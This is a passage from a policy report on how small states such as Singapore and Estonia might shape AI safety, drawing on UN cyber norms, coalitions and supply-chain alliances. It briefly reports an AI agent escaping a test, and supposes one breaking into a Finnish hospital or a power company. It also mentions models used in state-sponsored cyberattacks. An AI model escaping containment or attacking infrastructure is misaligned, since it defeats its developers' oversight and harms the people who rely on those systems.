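In a sense the Consensus has already worked, because participants came back and brought Chinese companies with them. Between the two meetings, Concordia AI, Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, which produced *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, invited people to a workshop, with IMDA's support, to discuss what was working and what was missing. But SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has the more ambitious goal of spurring international research collaboration, and meetings about the report are weak evidence that it has done so.

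Several later projects match the priorities, although the connection is uncertain:

| Project | Why it might show influence | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's joint tests and red-teaming | Both reports call for better evaluations | Singapore held a similar red-teaming challenge in 2024 |
| Accreditation of AI testers, announced on May 18, 2026 | Both reports support independent testing | Singapore already had a pilot with specialist testers by February 2025 |
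| Wong's incident pilot | Both reports recommend shared reporting and compare it with aviation | AsiaOne's account of his speech doesn't mention them |

The accreditation scheme described in AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* is meant to identify competent private testers. The minister announced it on the opening day of the second exchange, but may have chosen that day only because many of the relevant people were in town.

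Research plans at the large developers are even harder to credit to Singapore. The committee took many of its priorities from documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already published, so a laboratory working on one of them may be following its own plan. Better evidence would be a grant programme that a funder opened because of a gap the report identified, or a joint project that an American and a Chinese laboratory started after meeting in Singapore. A citation in a funding call would be weaker evidence if the funder had already supported the same work.

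In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. The gap might have been wider without the 2025 report, but no comparison exists that could show this.

### Is a list of priorities too easy to sign?

Critics can argue that a hundred people agreed because nobody had to give anything up. The 2025 report covers so much of the field that almost any safety researcher could find their own work in it. Truly ranking the priorities would mean choosing which projects should lose funding, and contributors from those projects would probably have objected. The 2026 report is more selective, with three groups of critical priorities, but it still recommends dozens of directions and sets no budgets or deadlines.

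IMDA officials responded to a related doubt in *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD, where they describe the Consensus as a common language, a shared research plan and the beginning of a dialogue. A common language can prevent misunderstandings. Arms control negotiators use "verification" to mean checking whether a state keeps its promises, while in the reports it means showing that an AI system meets its specification. Two governments could therefore agree to "verification" and expect different inspections.

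The Cold War offers some support for starting with technical experts. In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries on both sides met in Geneva and agreed on how a network of monitoring stations could detect nuclear tests. Their work helped make possible a treaty five years later, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because the three governments couldn't agree on inspections, and the experts couldn't decide how many foreign inspectors Moscow would admit.

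Governments had sent the experts to Geneva and were waiting for their answer, whereas the contributors in Singapore spoke for themselves, and neither the American nor the Chinese government had promised to act on what they wrote. The officials' argument is therefore plausible for narrow agreements that need common definitions, such as Wong's incident categories. Reporting failures under those categories would require American and Chinese developers to admit something embarrassing, which contributing to the Consensus did not require.

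## Cyber norms and what they teach about AI

Estonia and Singapore have spent years negotiating with Russia, China and the United States over attacks on computer networks. The main results are cyber norms, which are shared but usually not legally binding expectations of how states should behave in those networks. Every UN member has endorsed eleven of them, yet governments still accuse each other of attacks that the norms were meant to prevent. The talks are the closest precedent for what a small state could achieve on AI by persuasion.

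### What Estonia did after 2007

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of central Tallinn. Riots followed, and for about three weeks thousands of hijacked computers flooded the websites of the government, banks and newspapers with requests until the sites could no longer serve real visitors. Many people suspected the Russian state, but nobody has definitively established who was responsible, according to Großwald's *Estonia's Cyber Defence Architecture*. Russia refused Estonia's request for legal assistance with the investigation.

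Estonia had proposed a NATO cyber defence centre three years before the attacks, and the attacks gave its allies a reason to join. Seven countries founded the centre in Tallinn in May 2008, and NATO accredited it that October. It does research, trains officials and runs a large annual exercise in which national teams defend simulated networks. The member countries pay for it. It is outside NATO's chain of command, so it can't give orders.

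The centre is best known for the Tallinn Manuals. In 2009 it invited about twenty legal and military experts, led by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, to work out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The first manual, from 2013, has 95 rules and deals mainly with war. The second, from 2017, has 154 and also covers peacetime. The experts had to agree on the wording of every rule, and they recorded their disagreements in the commentary. Nearly all the experts in the first group came from NATO countries or their close partners. The second group included experts from China, Belarus and Thailand, and the Dutch government arranged for more than 50 states to comment on drafts.

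Neither manual binds any state. A treaty binds the states that agree to it, and customary law comes from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. The manuals are neither, because the experts spoke only for themselves and no government adopted their text. In 2018, Britain's attorney general rejected the view behind one of the 2017 rules, that a cyber operation can be unlawful simply because it violates another state's sovereignty.

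The manuals are still useful to a foreign ministry writing its first position on the subject. According to the Stimson Center, an American research institute, more than 35 states have published such positions, though the center gives much of the credit to the UN talks. Estonia went further than the manuals in 2019, when its president said that a state may take countermeasures on behalf of an attacked state. This would help a country that can't retaliate much by itself. France rejected the idea, but a few other states, such as Costa Rica, later accepted it.

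Estonia also had an expert in five successive UN groups on cyber security from 2009, although each had only 15 to 25 members. It was an elected member of the Security Council in June 2021 and used its month as president to hold the Council's first formal meeting on cyber security. The Council adopted no resolution, but it had now treated cyberattacks as a question of international peace.

### The eleven norms

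Experts from 20 countries, including Estonia, China, Russia and the United States, agreed on the norms in June 2015. They appear in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which letters them from (a) to (k):

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make networks more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Weigh all the evidence about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker |
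| (c) | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Share information and help to prosecute criminals and terrorists |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression |
| (f) | Not damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond when another state under attack asks for help |
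| (i) | Keep supply chains secure and stop malicious tools from spreading |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of software flaws, and share fixes |
| (k) | Not attack other states' emergency response teams, or use their own teams to attack |

Norm (f) mostly repeats an existing prohibition, because it covers only activity that already breaches a state's obligations under international law. *Unpacking United Nations OEWG on ICT* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observes that governments still mix voluntary expectations with binding rules in UN talks on cyber norms. The norm also leaves each state to decide which of its systems are critical. UN expert guidance from 2021 lists hospitals, energy, water and elections as examples, and Estonia could add its data exchange, X-Road.

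The word "intentionally" could be hard to apply to AI. Suppose a government tells an AI agent to copy documents from a foreign power company, and the agent causes a blackout by crashing the control system while trying to get in. The government ordered spying, which the norm doesn't clearly cover, and can truthfully deny that it meant to cause the blackout. The norm is also hard to apply to intruders who enter a power network and wait, because they have not yet damaged anything. In 2025 the United States wanted the UN's final text to mention this practice, but other states would not agree, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*.

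Norm (j) concerns software flaws that an attacker could exploit. Usually the person who finds one tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and they publish the details once users can install it. Under the norm, states should encourage this, but it doesn't stop a government from keeping a flaw secret for its own spies. In 2025, El Salvador proposed adding the norm to a list of confidence-building measures. The proposal failed after the Netherlands, Israel and the EU, to which Estonia and Finland belong, opposed it.

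### Singapore in the chair

From 2021 to 2025, Singapore's UN ambassador, Burhan Gafoor, chaired a working group on cyber security that was open to all 193 UN members. It worked by consensus, so any state could block a decision. The group set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact in an emergency, and ran exercises to practise using it. By July 2025, more than 115 states were participating in the directory (Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025)). The group also agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures.

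The hardest task in its final week was designing a permanent successor. Gafoor's draft gave the successor three specialist groups, including one on international law. Many African and Latin American states wanted that group. The United States opposed it because some governments had said they would use it to promote a binding treaty, which Russia and Iran had sought throughout. Estonia, Australia and the EU preferred to discuss law in every group rather than in a separate one. China thought a separate group would upset the balance between law and norms.

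Gafoor removed the law group and proposed two groups, one for specific security challenges and one for helping countries build up their defences, with law as a possible subject in both. Few governments liked the result, but none disliked it enough to veto it. In a letter on July 10, the day before the deadline, Gafoor (2025) asked delegations for the "utmost flexibility" and warned that reopening any part of the package could bring down the rest. The delegations adopted the package the next morning. The successor is usually called the Global Mechanism, but its full name is a compromise that joins the titles France and Russia had proposed.

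To reach consensus, delegations postponed a checklist for putting the norms into practice and a UN fund for poorer countries. Finland and several other states had supported a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to a use of force, but it was dropped because Russia, Cuba and Iran objected. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) still says that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to the use of digital technology, so Global Partners Digital (2025) is too harsh in saying that Gafoor removed earlier language reaffirming that international law applies. The delegates did drop a reference to a Red Cross conference resolution on protecting civilians.

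It is hard to say how much of the agreement was Singapore's doing. The chair chose what went into each draft and when to stop negotiating, which matters a lot when everyone has a veto. But a Swiss diplomat had already led a similar group to consensus in 2021, and an expert group under a German chair had failed in 2017, when the big powers disagreed about the law of self-defence and countermeasures. A skilled chair from a country outside the main rivalries probably helps if the rivals prefer a weak text to no text.

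### The permanent body so far

The Global Mechanism held its first full meeting in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026, under El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* summarises the week. Delegations adopted an agenda, and López named Australia and Egypt to lead the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the group on building defences. Nicaragua and Venezuela complained that members should have chosen the group leaders. Some states also objected to accrediting outside organisations, including the research institute Chatham House.

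The Mechanism has produced procedures but no new norms. Its two groups are due to meet for the first time from December 7 to 11, 2026, to discuss critical infrastructure (Association for Progressive Communications' *Fostering gender-responsive approaches and human rights at the UN Global Mechanism*). That is 17 months after the agreement to create them.

### Why Estonia succeeded, as far as it did

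In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described how norms grow. At first a few committed people or governments, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade others that some behaviour is wrong. They need an organisation to give them a platform. Once about a third of states have accepted the norm, including those whose refusal would make it pointless, it spreads quickly because the others want to look respectable. Finally, people take the norm for granted and follow it without debate, as most governments now do with women's right to vote.

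Estonia fits the first stage well. The attacks gave it a reason to speak, and the Tallinn centre gave it a platform. But the 2015 norms did not spread as the theory predicts. Estonia and its allies never had to persuade a third of the UN's members, about 64 states, one at a time. Six months after 20 experts agreed on the text, the General Assembly, without a vote, called on all members to be guided by it. Most governments accepted norms they had not helped write, and doing so required almost nothing of them.

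Norm (j) has come closest to the last stage, at least in Europe. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in one. Finland and Singapore have recognised each other's security labels for smart home devices since 2021. Both labels draw on a European standard that requires manufacturers to offer a way to report flaws, so a manufacturer that wants a label must do this even if it doesn't know about the UN norms.

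*Small States, Big Ideas* (Crandall and Allan, 2015) found that NATO membership helped Estonia promote cyber norms, but only up to a point. Attackers also disabled many of Georgia's government websites during its 2008 war with Russia, but Georgia was outside NATO and never gained a similar role, so being a victim was not enough. Membership also had a drawback, because Russian officials could dismiss the first Tallinn Manual as a NATO project that made cyberwar legitimate.

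American support may explain the 2015 norms better than anything Estonia did. Grigsby points out in *The 2015 GGE Report* that the United States had already been promoting several of them. A month before the experts finished, Secretary of State John Kerry listed rules very similar to norms (f), (h) and (k) in a speech in Seoul. In Long's terms, Estonia had derivative power, meaning influence through a stronger partner. Estonia deserves more credit for the manuals and the Security Council meeting, which might not have happened without it.

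AI norms lack the kind of great-power sponsor that helped get the cyber norms agreed. In the 2025 cyber talks, the United States and Israel warned against giving too much attention to the risks of new technologies. An Estonian campaign for AI norms would still begin with the country's reputation and its allies.

### Do states obey?

The General Assembly endorsed the norms on December 23, 2015. On the same day, attackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 230,000 customers. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, although a Russian expert had agreed to the norms only six months earlier. Other incidents followed:

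| Incident | Whom governments or investigators blame | Does norm (f) cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017: malicious code spread from Ukraine and disabled companies and hospitals worldwide | Russia | Yes, if the damage was intentional |
| Viasat, 2022: an attack on a satellite network cut communications as Russia invaded Ukraine | Russia | Probably, though the law of war also applies |
| Volt Typhoon, revealed in 2023: intruders kept long-term access to American infrastructure | China | Unclear, because they did no damage |
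| UNC3886, revealed in July 2025: intruders attacked critical infrastructure in Singapore | A group that private investigators link to China | Unclear if they were only spying |

Russia and China deny responsibility. Western governments also face allegations. In 2019, The New York Times reported that the United States had planted code in Russia's electricity grid. President Trump denied the report.

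Malicious operations against critical infrastructure and supplies of food and energy rose in 2021, when two UN groups reaffirmed the norms, according to Pytlak in *Cyberspace and the malicious use of information and communications technology*. The working group's final report calls the continuing increase in incidents very disturbing. Singapore announced the attack by UNC3886 a week after Gafoor's success in New York, but did not attribute it to a country.

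These figures can't show that the norms had no effect, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them. *How can small states deter cyberattacks*, a thesis on Estonia and Singapore, uses a more realistic test: whether adversaries refrain from large, destructive attacks and whether the victim quickly contains the rest. By that standard both countries have done fairly well, but norms may not be the reason. In August 2022, Estonia removed another Soviet monument, a tank in Narva, and then faced what officials called its heaviest flood of attack traffic since 2007. The attackers showed no more restraint than in 2007, but Estonia's defences were much better, and most Estonians noticed nothing.

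Governments accused of cyberattacks deny them instead of claiming a right to carry them out. I think this is only weak evidence that norms influence them, because a government would deny a secret operation anyway to protect its methods.

### What changes when AI does the work

The eleven norms are addressed to states, but a few companies control the most capable models. Suppose an American developer's agent escapes from a test, as one of OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, and breaks into a Finnish hospital. Under norm (c), the United States should act once it learns of an internationally wrongful act on its territory, but a company's accident may not count as one. Norm (h) covers requests to stop "malicious" activity, and an accident isn't clearly malicious. Finland would probably get help if it asked, but the norms would give it little basis for insisting.

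AI could make attackers easier or harder to identify, depending on the model they use. If an attacker rents a closed model, its developer has records of the instructions and may recognise the customer. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its programming tool against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. Estonia had nothing like those records when it was attacked in 2007. However, a victim has to trust a foreign company's account of them, and if the attacker downloads a model and runs it privately, no developer holds any records.

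Norms that rely on asking another state for help can be too slow against AI agents. Under the UN's 2021 guidance, a state that suffers an attack notifies the country the attack seems to come from, which should acknowledge the message and take reasonable steps to investigate and stop the activity. Suppose an AI agent on a foreign server is switching off the pumps of an Estonian waterworks. If the agent needs ten minutes, and two officials need six hours to find each other, identify the server and have it disconnected, the procedure helps only with the aftermath. Governments could save hours by agreeing in advance which evidence justifies an immediate disconnection, but a forged request could then disconnect an uninvolved hospital.

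Models that find flaws strain norm (j) the most, because people still have to write, check and install most of the fixes. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a month and the software's makers can repair 100 a month. After 90 days, the notice researchers often give before publishing, the makers will have fixed about 300. Whoever runs the model must then either reveal the other 700 to attackers or keep a secret stockpile that a thief or a government might want. AI can help write the fixes too, but a hospital or power company may need weeks to test one before installing it.

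### How Singapore and Estonia responded in 2026

The problem is real, although these numbers are invented. ORF Middle East reports that Anthropic's Mythos found flaws that 27 years of expert testing had missed in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish.

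Singapore, which had no access to Mythos that spring, concentrated on its defences. Its central bank called in the chief executives of major banks to discuss the risk. This was a sensible use of its powers, since a bank can install updates faster and separate its most important systems without access to the model. But a bank that doesn't know which flaws the model has found can't tell which systems to fix first.

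By October, Singapore was also making a diplomatic case. In a speech, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for "a new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He presented the UN working group as proof that a divided world can still agree on norms, and warned that conflicts could now escalate at machine speed. He did not propose wording for a norm. His comparison with the working group also leaves out the companies, which had no vote there but would have to accept most of the new duties.

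Estonia relies more on the EU, through ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and the 24-hour rule for makers of digital products, which applies in Estonia as it does in Germany. But the rule covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting. If a developer's model finds a dangerous flaw in software that Estonian hospitals use before anyone exploits it, the rule gives Estonia no right to an early warning.

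### Proposals for new norms

At the Global Mechanism's July meeting, France, Japan and Brazil were among the states that said AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and easier for less skilled groups. Several delegations nevertheless wanted to avoid repeating other UN bodies' work on AI. But the UN's AI dialogue, in which Estonia has a leading role, covers only non-military uses, so a military AI agent that attacks a power station could fall outside that dialogue and receive little attention in the cyber security talks.

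Governments could fill part of the gap by interpreting existing norms. In the 2025 report they proposed, under norm (i), to ensure that commercial hacking tools are sold and used in line with international law. They could apply the same language to an AI model whose developer has removed its safeguards for selected customers. France and Britain already lead separate talks on hacking tools, called the Pall Mall Process. Because the process includes the companies that sell these tools, it is a better example for AI than a forum of states alone.

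A political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 is closer to a rule for agents. Estonia, Finland and Singapore have endorsed it, and it includes a commitment to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not joined, and outsiders cannot check whether a system used in a secret cyber operation can be switched off.

An extension of norm (j) would be easier to check. Governments could ask developers and agencies whose models find serious flaws in widely used software to alert the emergency response teams of all affected countries, either when they tell the software's maker or as soon as a fix exists. Small states would gain most, because they are less likely to be among a developer's chosen partners. The contact directory Singapore helped build already lists officials in more than 115 countries. But each extra recipient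 makes a leak more likely, and some of those governments would use the warning to attack others before the fix arrived. American developers would therefore probably start with a short list of trusted countries, and Estonia and Singapore would have a better chance of being on it than most.

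## Coalitions of small states and middle powers

Small states that can't influence a developer or a great power alone can form coalitions to pool their votes, staff, test results, public purchasing and access to their markets. In 2026 the United States and China were also recruiting members for their own AI groups, and could offer them far more than small states can offer each other.

### What members can pool

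Votes are the easiest thing for small states to pool. The Forum of Small States, an informal group that Singapore helped to set up at the United Nations in 1992, has 108 members. If they all voted the same way, they could pass an ordinary General Assembly resolution. Questions that the UN Charter treats as important need two-thirds of the votes, or 129 if all 193 members vote, so the forum would need another 21 votes. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Other small states could help get it adopted, but it would bind only the countries that ratified it.

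Members can share test results and prompts without giving anything up. If New Zealand publishes test prompts in Māori, Singapore can run them the next day. But members do give something up when they lend staff, because an evaluator whom Singapore lends to Rwanda for a month does no testing in Singapore that month.

Pooling market access is the most ambitious option and the hardest to sustain. The hypothetical developer in the compliance example earns €5 a year per resident and would pay €50 million a year to comply with a testing law. Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand together have about 20 million people. If all three passed the same law, the developer would earn about €100 million there and stay. Without Switzerland, it would earn about €56 million, just enough to make staying worthwhile. If New Zealand also dropped out, the developer would leave Singapore.

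Each government would be tempted to drop out of the coalition, because a country that doesn't pass the law keeps access to the model whatever the others do, and avoids a dispute with the US government. Estonia and Finland would have little room to join, because the AI Act already sets model developers' duties for the whole EU.

Small states cooperate best when they fear the same thing. The 39 members of the Alliance of Small Island States all face rising seas. They campaigned for years to limit global warming to 1.5°C, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 included this as a goal, though global emissions kept rising afterwards. Small states don't share a similar fear of AI. Rwanda has roughly one doctor for every 10,000 patients and wants AI to help nurses decide who needs urgent care. Singapore needs a steady supply of chips for its data centres, while Estonia and Finland don't want a dispute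 about AI to weaken American support for their defence.

Governments also tend to put access to AI ahead of safety. The organisers of the UN's July 2026 dialogue on AI received more than 1,500 written submissions before it took place. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A coalition that asks its members what they want will therefore probably spend most of its time on adoption.

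### The AI Playbook for Small States

Singapore's IMDA started the Digital Forum of Small States in October 2022 as the digital branch of the older Forum of Small States, for officials who make digital policy. Consultations on a shared guide to AI began in early 2024, and Singapore announced the project that May, according to Human Resources Online. Singapore and Rwanda launched the guide, the *AI Playbook for Small States*, in New York on September 22, 2024.

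IMDA asked all the members what made AI difficult for them and what help they needed. They said they lacked money, data and skilled people, and that their domestic markets were too small to bring down costs or give them a say in how AI develops. Singapore and Rwanda then collected examples of what governments were already doing. They credit 24 other countries, including Estonia and Finland, and two UN agencies.

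| Chapter | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Skills, computing power and data | 5 | A Swiss-led network that shares supercomputers with researchers abroad |
| AI in business and government | 3 | A Finnish trial of language models for drafting laws |
| Trust | 5 | Singapore's free testing software |
| International partnerships | 4 | Slovakia's work on the OECD's AI principles |

About 12 of the 17 cases concern skills, adoption or economic development. The rest cover principles, official guidance and testing. Only one is mainly about testing AI systems, and it describes Singapore's own testing tools, AI Verify and Moonshot. Advanced AI comes up only in passing. For instance, Singapore's framework for generative AI lists research on safety and alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) as one of nine areas that need work. None of the cases covers testing a frontier model before release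 or losing control of one.

The Playbook's advice suits a ministry that is just starting with AI. It recommends picking a few priority sectors, trying AI in a small public service before expanding its use, relying on existing privacy law where possible and borrowing open-source tests. But governments supplied the success stories, and few include measurements. For example, the Playbook credits AI with higher crop yields in Mauritius without giving a figure or a comparison. In *Singapore and Rwanda launch world's first AI playbook for small states*, the law firm Baker McKenzie called the Playbook another set of "best practices" in keeping with Singapore's pro-business approach.

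IMDA promised to update the Playbook periodically, but in May 2026 it was still offering the September 2024 edition. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued AI Playbook for Small States* lists only the original release. An edition that old is of little use to a government deciding what an AI agent may do with its citizens' records.

It is harder to establish whether governments have used the Playbook than whether it has been revised. By September 2024, officials from more than 25 countries had attended the forum's one-week courses on digital policy, but the courses began before the Playbook existed and also cover other subjects, so attendance is weak evidence of use. A government may also have copied one of the cases without saying where it found the idea. The evidence would be convincing if a ministry changed its rules or began testing its systems after reading the Playbook, and could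 say what improved.

### Three other kinds of agreement

Singapore, Estonia and Finland also belong to smaller groups whose members have more in common:

| Agreement | What members agreed on AI | Legal force | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordic-Baltic declaration, 2018 | To improve skills and access to data, develop ethical guidelines and avoid unnecessary regulation | None | A Nordic AI centre, launched in 2025 |
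| ASEAN guide, 2024, extended in 2025 | Principles and practical advice for organisations that develop or use AI | Voluntary | Regional guidance modelled on Singapore's |
| Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, 2020 | To try to promote frameworks for trusted, safe and responsible AI | A treaty, but only a duty to try | Similar clauses in Singapore's later agreements with Australia and Britain |

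The Nordic and Baltic ministers signed their declaration three years before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Binding EU law has since overtaken much of it for Estonia, Finland and the other EU members, but practical cooperation between neighbours remains. The Nordic governments' joint council funds the AI centre, New Nordics AI, which mainly promotes the use of AI. Estonia and Finland have done more with ordinary digital services. Since 2019, for example, Finnish patients have been able to collect prescriptions from Estonian pharmacies. Such projects give the two governments experience of trusting each other's records, which they would need before one country's AI agents could use the other's services.

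Singapore can spread its methods through ASEAN without binding other members. In May 2024 it published a framework for generative AI, with nine areas for governments and companies to work on. The following January, ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed an expanded regional guide organised around the same nine areas. Members were still free to adopt binding rules, and Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025.

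ASEAN leaders agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network, which Malaysia had promoted. The network relies on voluntary cooperation. Few members have a dedicated testing institute, so the network will probably depend heavily on Singapore's at first.

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027. It plans to promote shared AI tools and make it easier for companies to use data across borders (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). It will also try to bring members' approaches to AI governance closer together (Goh, *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair*, 2026). The first two aims should be easier, because a small business in Jakarta can benefit from a shared tool even if Indonesia and Vietnam never agree on regulation.

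Singapore, New Zealand and Chile designed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) as a treaty that others could join. Under its article on AI, members "shall endeavour" to promote governance frameworks and to take account of principles such as transparency and fairness. A government could meet that duty by publishing a guide, so another member would have little chance of winning a dispute over compliance.

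DEPA's small founders have leverage over larger states that want to join, because applicants need the existing members' consent. South Korea joined in 2024 after negotiating with the three founders. China applied in 2021, and New Zealand can delay its accession by withholding consent. The founders could ask applicants for more on AI, such as a promise to exchange incident reports. But further demands would make membership less attractive, and the founders would have to accept the same duties themselves.

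### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The United States leads Pax Silica, which aims to protect supplies of the minerals, chips and computing power that AI needs. Its December 2025 declaration isn't binding. Ten more partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24. China's World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai, offers countries a forum for developing AI together. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July.

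Singapore signed the Pax Silica declaration when the group began. Estonia and Finland are involved at least through the EU, which joined in June with nine other partners. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that France at first opposed EU membership. It mentions only Kazakhstan as a member of both Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation, which suggests that Singapore has not joined the Chinese one. Estonia and Finland, as NATO members on Russia's border, have even less reason to join it.

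Both groups can offer things that the Digital Forum of Small States can't. After the June summit, the US State Department announced funding for three projects, worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The work is to start at Panama's ports and customs, with a pilot of a system that checks where chips and minerals come from and speeds up trusted shipments. China can offer a founding seat in a new organisation, and its companies already give away models that a poor country couldn't otherwise afford.

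Membership of Pax Silica may also restrict what else a country can join. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to the 35 countries that signed a broader American statement on AI. The letter warns that countries can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Its immediate target was China's organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a group of middle powers unconnected to China. Reuters couldn't establish whether the department would send the letter. Even as a draft, it gives a small state reason to ask Washington before joining an ambitious coalition.

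Signing also did not guarantee Singapore easy access to chips. By mid-November, when Singapore had been a signatory for almost a year, new American rules required companies there and in four other countries to apply for export licences for advanced chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). Singapore may still get licences faster than a non-signatory would.

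That same week, the United States, India and eight other countries signed another declaration under Pax Silica, in which they called protecting technology supply chains a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

Singapore would rather not take sides between suppliers. On June 17, five days after the American directive on Anthropic's models, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said countries should choose AI for what it can do rather than where it comes from. In AsiaOne's *Choose value over origin* (2026), she describes AI sovereignty as the freedom to make smart choices. Countries have less of that freedom with chips and closed models, because the seller's government can withhold them.

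### What middle powers might do together

Some researchers want middle powers to build the AI they now import. Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that mid-sized economies could produce competitive frontier models if they combined their computing power. *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes a less ambitious coalition in which each country specialises in what it does well and members share just enough computing power to make their dependence on the United States and China reversible.

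Brookings doesn't expect any group of middle powers to match the United States or China across all of AI. It recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and other uses where buyers care who controls the system. The governments would commit to buying from each other's companies, which would give those companies a reliable income and data from real use. Estonia could be a useful early customer, and its experience with identity and access logs would be relevant to such systems.

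The plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings thinks the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. The United States would also keep some influence. Japan's Noetra project, which develops models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips that fall under US jurisdiction. Brookings also expects Washington to respond to such a coalition, perhaps with conditions on chip licences or pressure through security ties.

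Middle powers want different things from the AI industry. Vietnam hopes to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years, while Britain invests public money in young AI companies, according to the Bennett School (2026). Vietnam therefore gains when foreign chipmakers expand, whereas Britain wants its own companies to take business from foreign ones. The Carnegie Endowment expects middle powers to form shifting groups for particular projects instead of a united front. That would suit small states, which could join a project on AI testing without having to agree on trade or defence.

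Britain is the obvious country to organise a project on testing. Its AI Security Institute evaluated Mythos in April 2026. Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from that work, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

In October, Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argued that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do it. Britain can share its experience of testing frontier models, which few other governments have. But its institute depends on American developers for access, so Britain is more likely to lead a group that shares methods than one that confronts those developers. Small states would benefit from the methods if the group extended beyond the larger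 countries Kendall named.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends using the presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but says Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Middle powers can prepare such an agreement, but they can't replace those two countries, whose companies would have to follow it.

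A March report from Chatham House (2026) is more pessimistic, considering coordination close to impossible under present conditions and urging governments and companies to plan for what they would do after an AI crisis. Preparing early has a good precedent in nuclear safety. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. Within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification. A coalition of small states could prepare for an AI crisis in the same way, for instance by trying out Prime Minister Wong's proposed incident-reporting pilot among its members.

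### Bringing in the companies

Singapore's proposed compact would involve AI companies as well as governments. In the October speech that called for it, Foreign Minister Balakrishnan argued that companies' decisions about access, deployment and safeguards affect other countries' economies and security. He compared the largest technology companies to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies and negotiated treaties, though he said he hoped the comparison wasn't exact (Chee). Two weeks later Teo Chee Hean, the chairman of the state investor Temasek, recommended "polylateral" arrangements that include companies and non-governmental organisations, including on safeguards for AI, according to CNA's *Small countries need more cooperation with companies, NGOs in fractured world* (2026).

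Incident reporting, for example, depends on developers' cooperation. OpenAI has said it supports Singapore's call for openness about incidents, though this was easy to support because Wong's pilot would be voluntary.

A compact with companies also wouldn't bind their home governments. No promise to Singapore could have allowed Anthropic to ignore the June directive. A company could still promise customers useful things within the law, such as prompt notice of a cutoff, help moving to another model and continued access to older models.

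Singapore has signed its agreements with Anthropic and Microsoft on its own. A coalition could ask each developer for one agreement covering all its members. Developers might welcome this because they would have one set of confidentiality rules and one contact for urgent warnings. Singapore might be less keen, since it would have to share relationships it now has to itself.

### What a coalition could offer or withhold

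A coalition of small states could contribute most by offering developers a test that no single member could run. Before releasing a model, a developer might get results in a dozen smaller languages, based on real tasks from public services and graded by native speakers. In return, every member would get early access to the model, or at least to the results. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals offering about $10 million, also names independent evaluation and neutral checks on agreements as roles open to middle powers. However, the coalition would gain little by refusing to run such tests, because developers can release a model without them.

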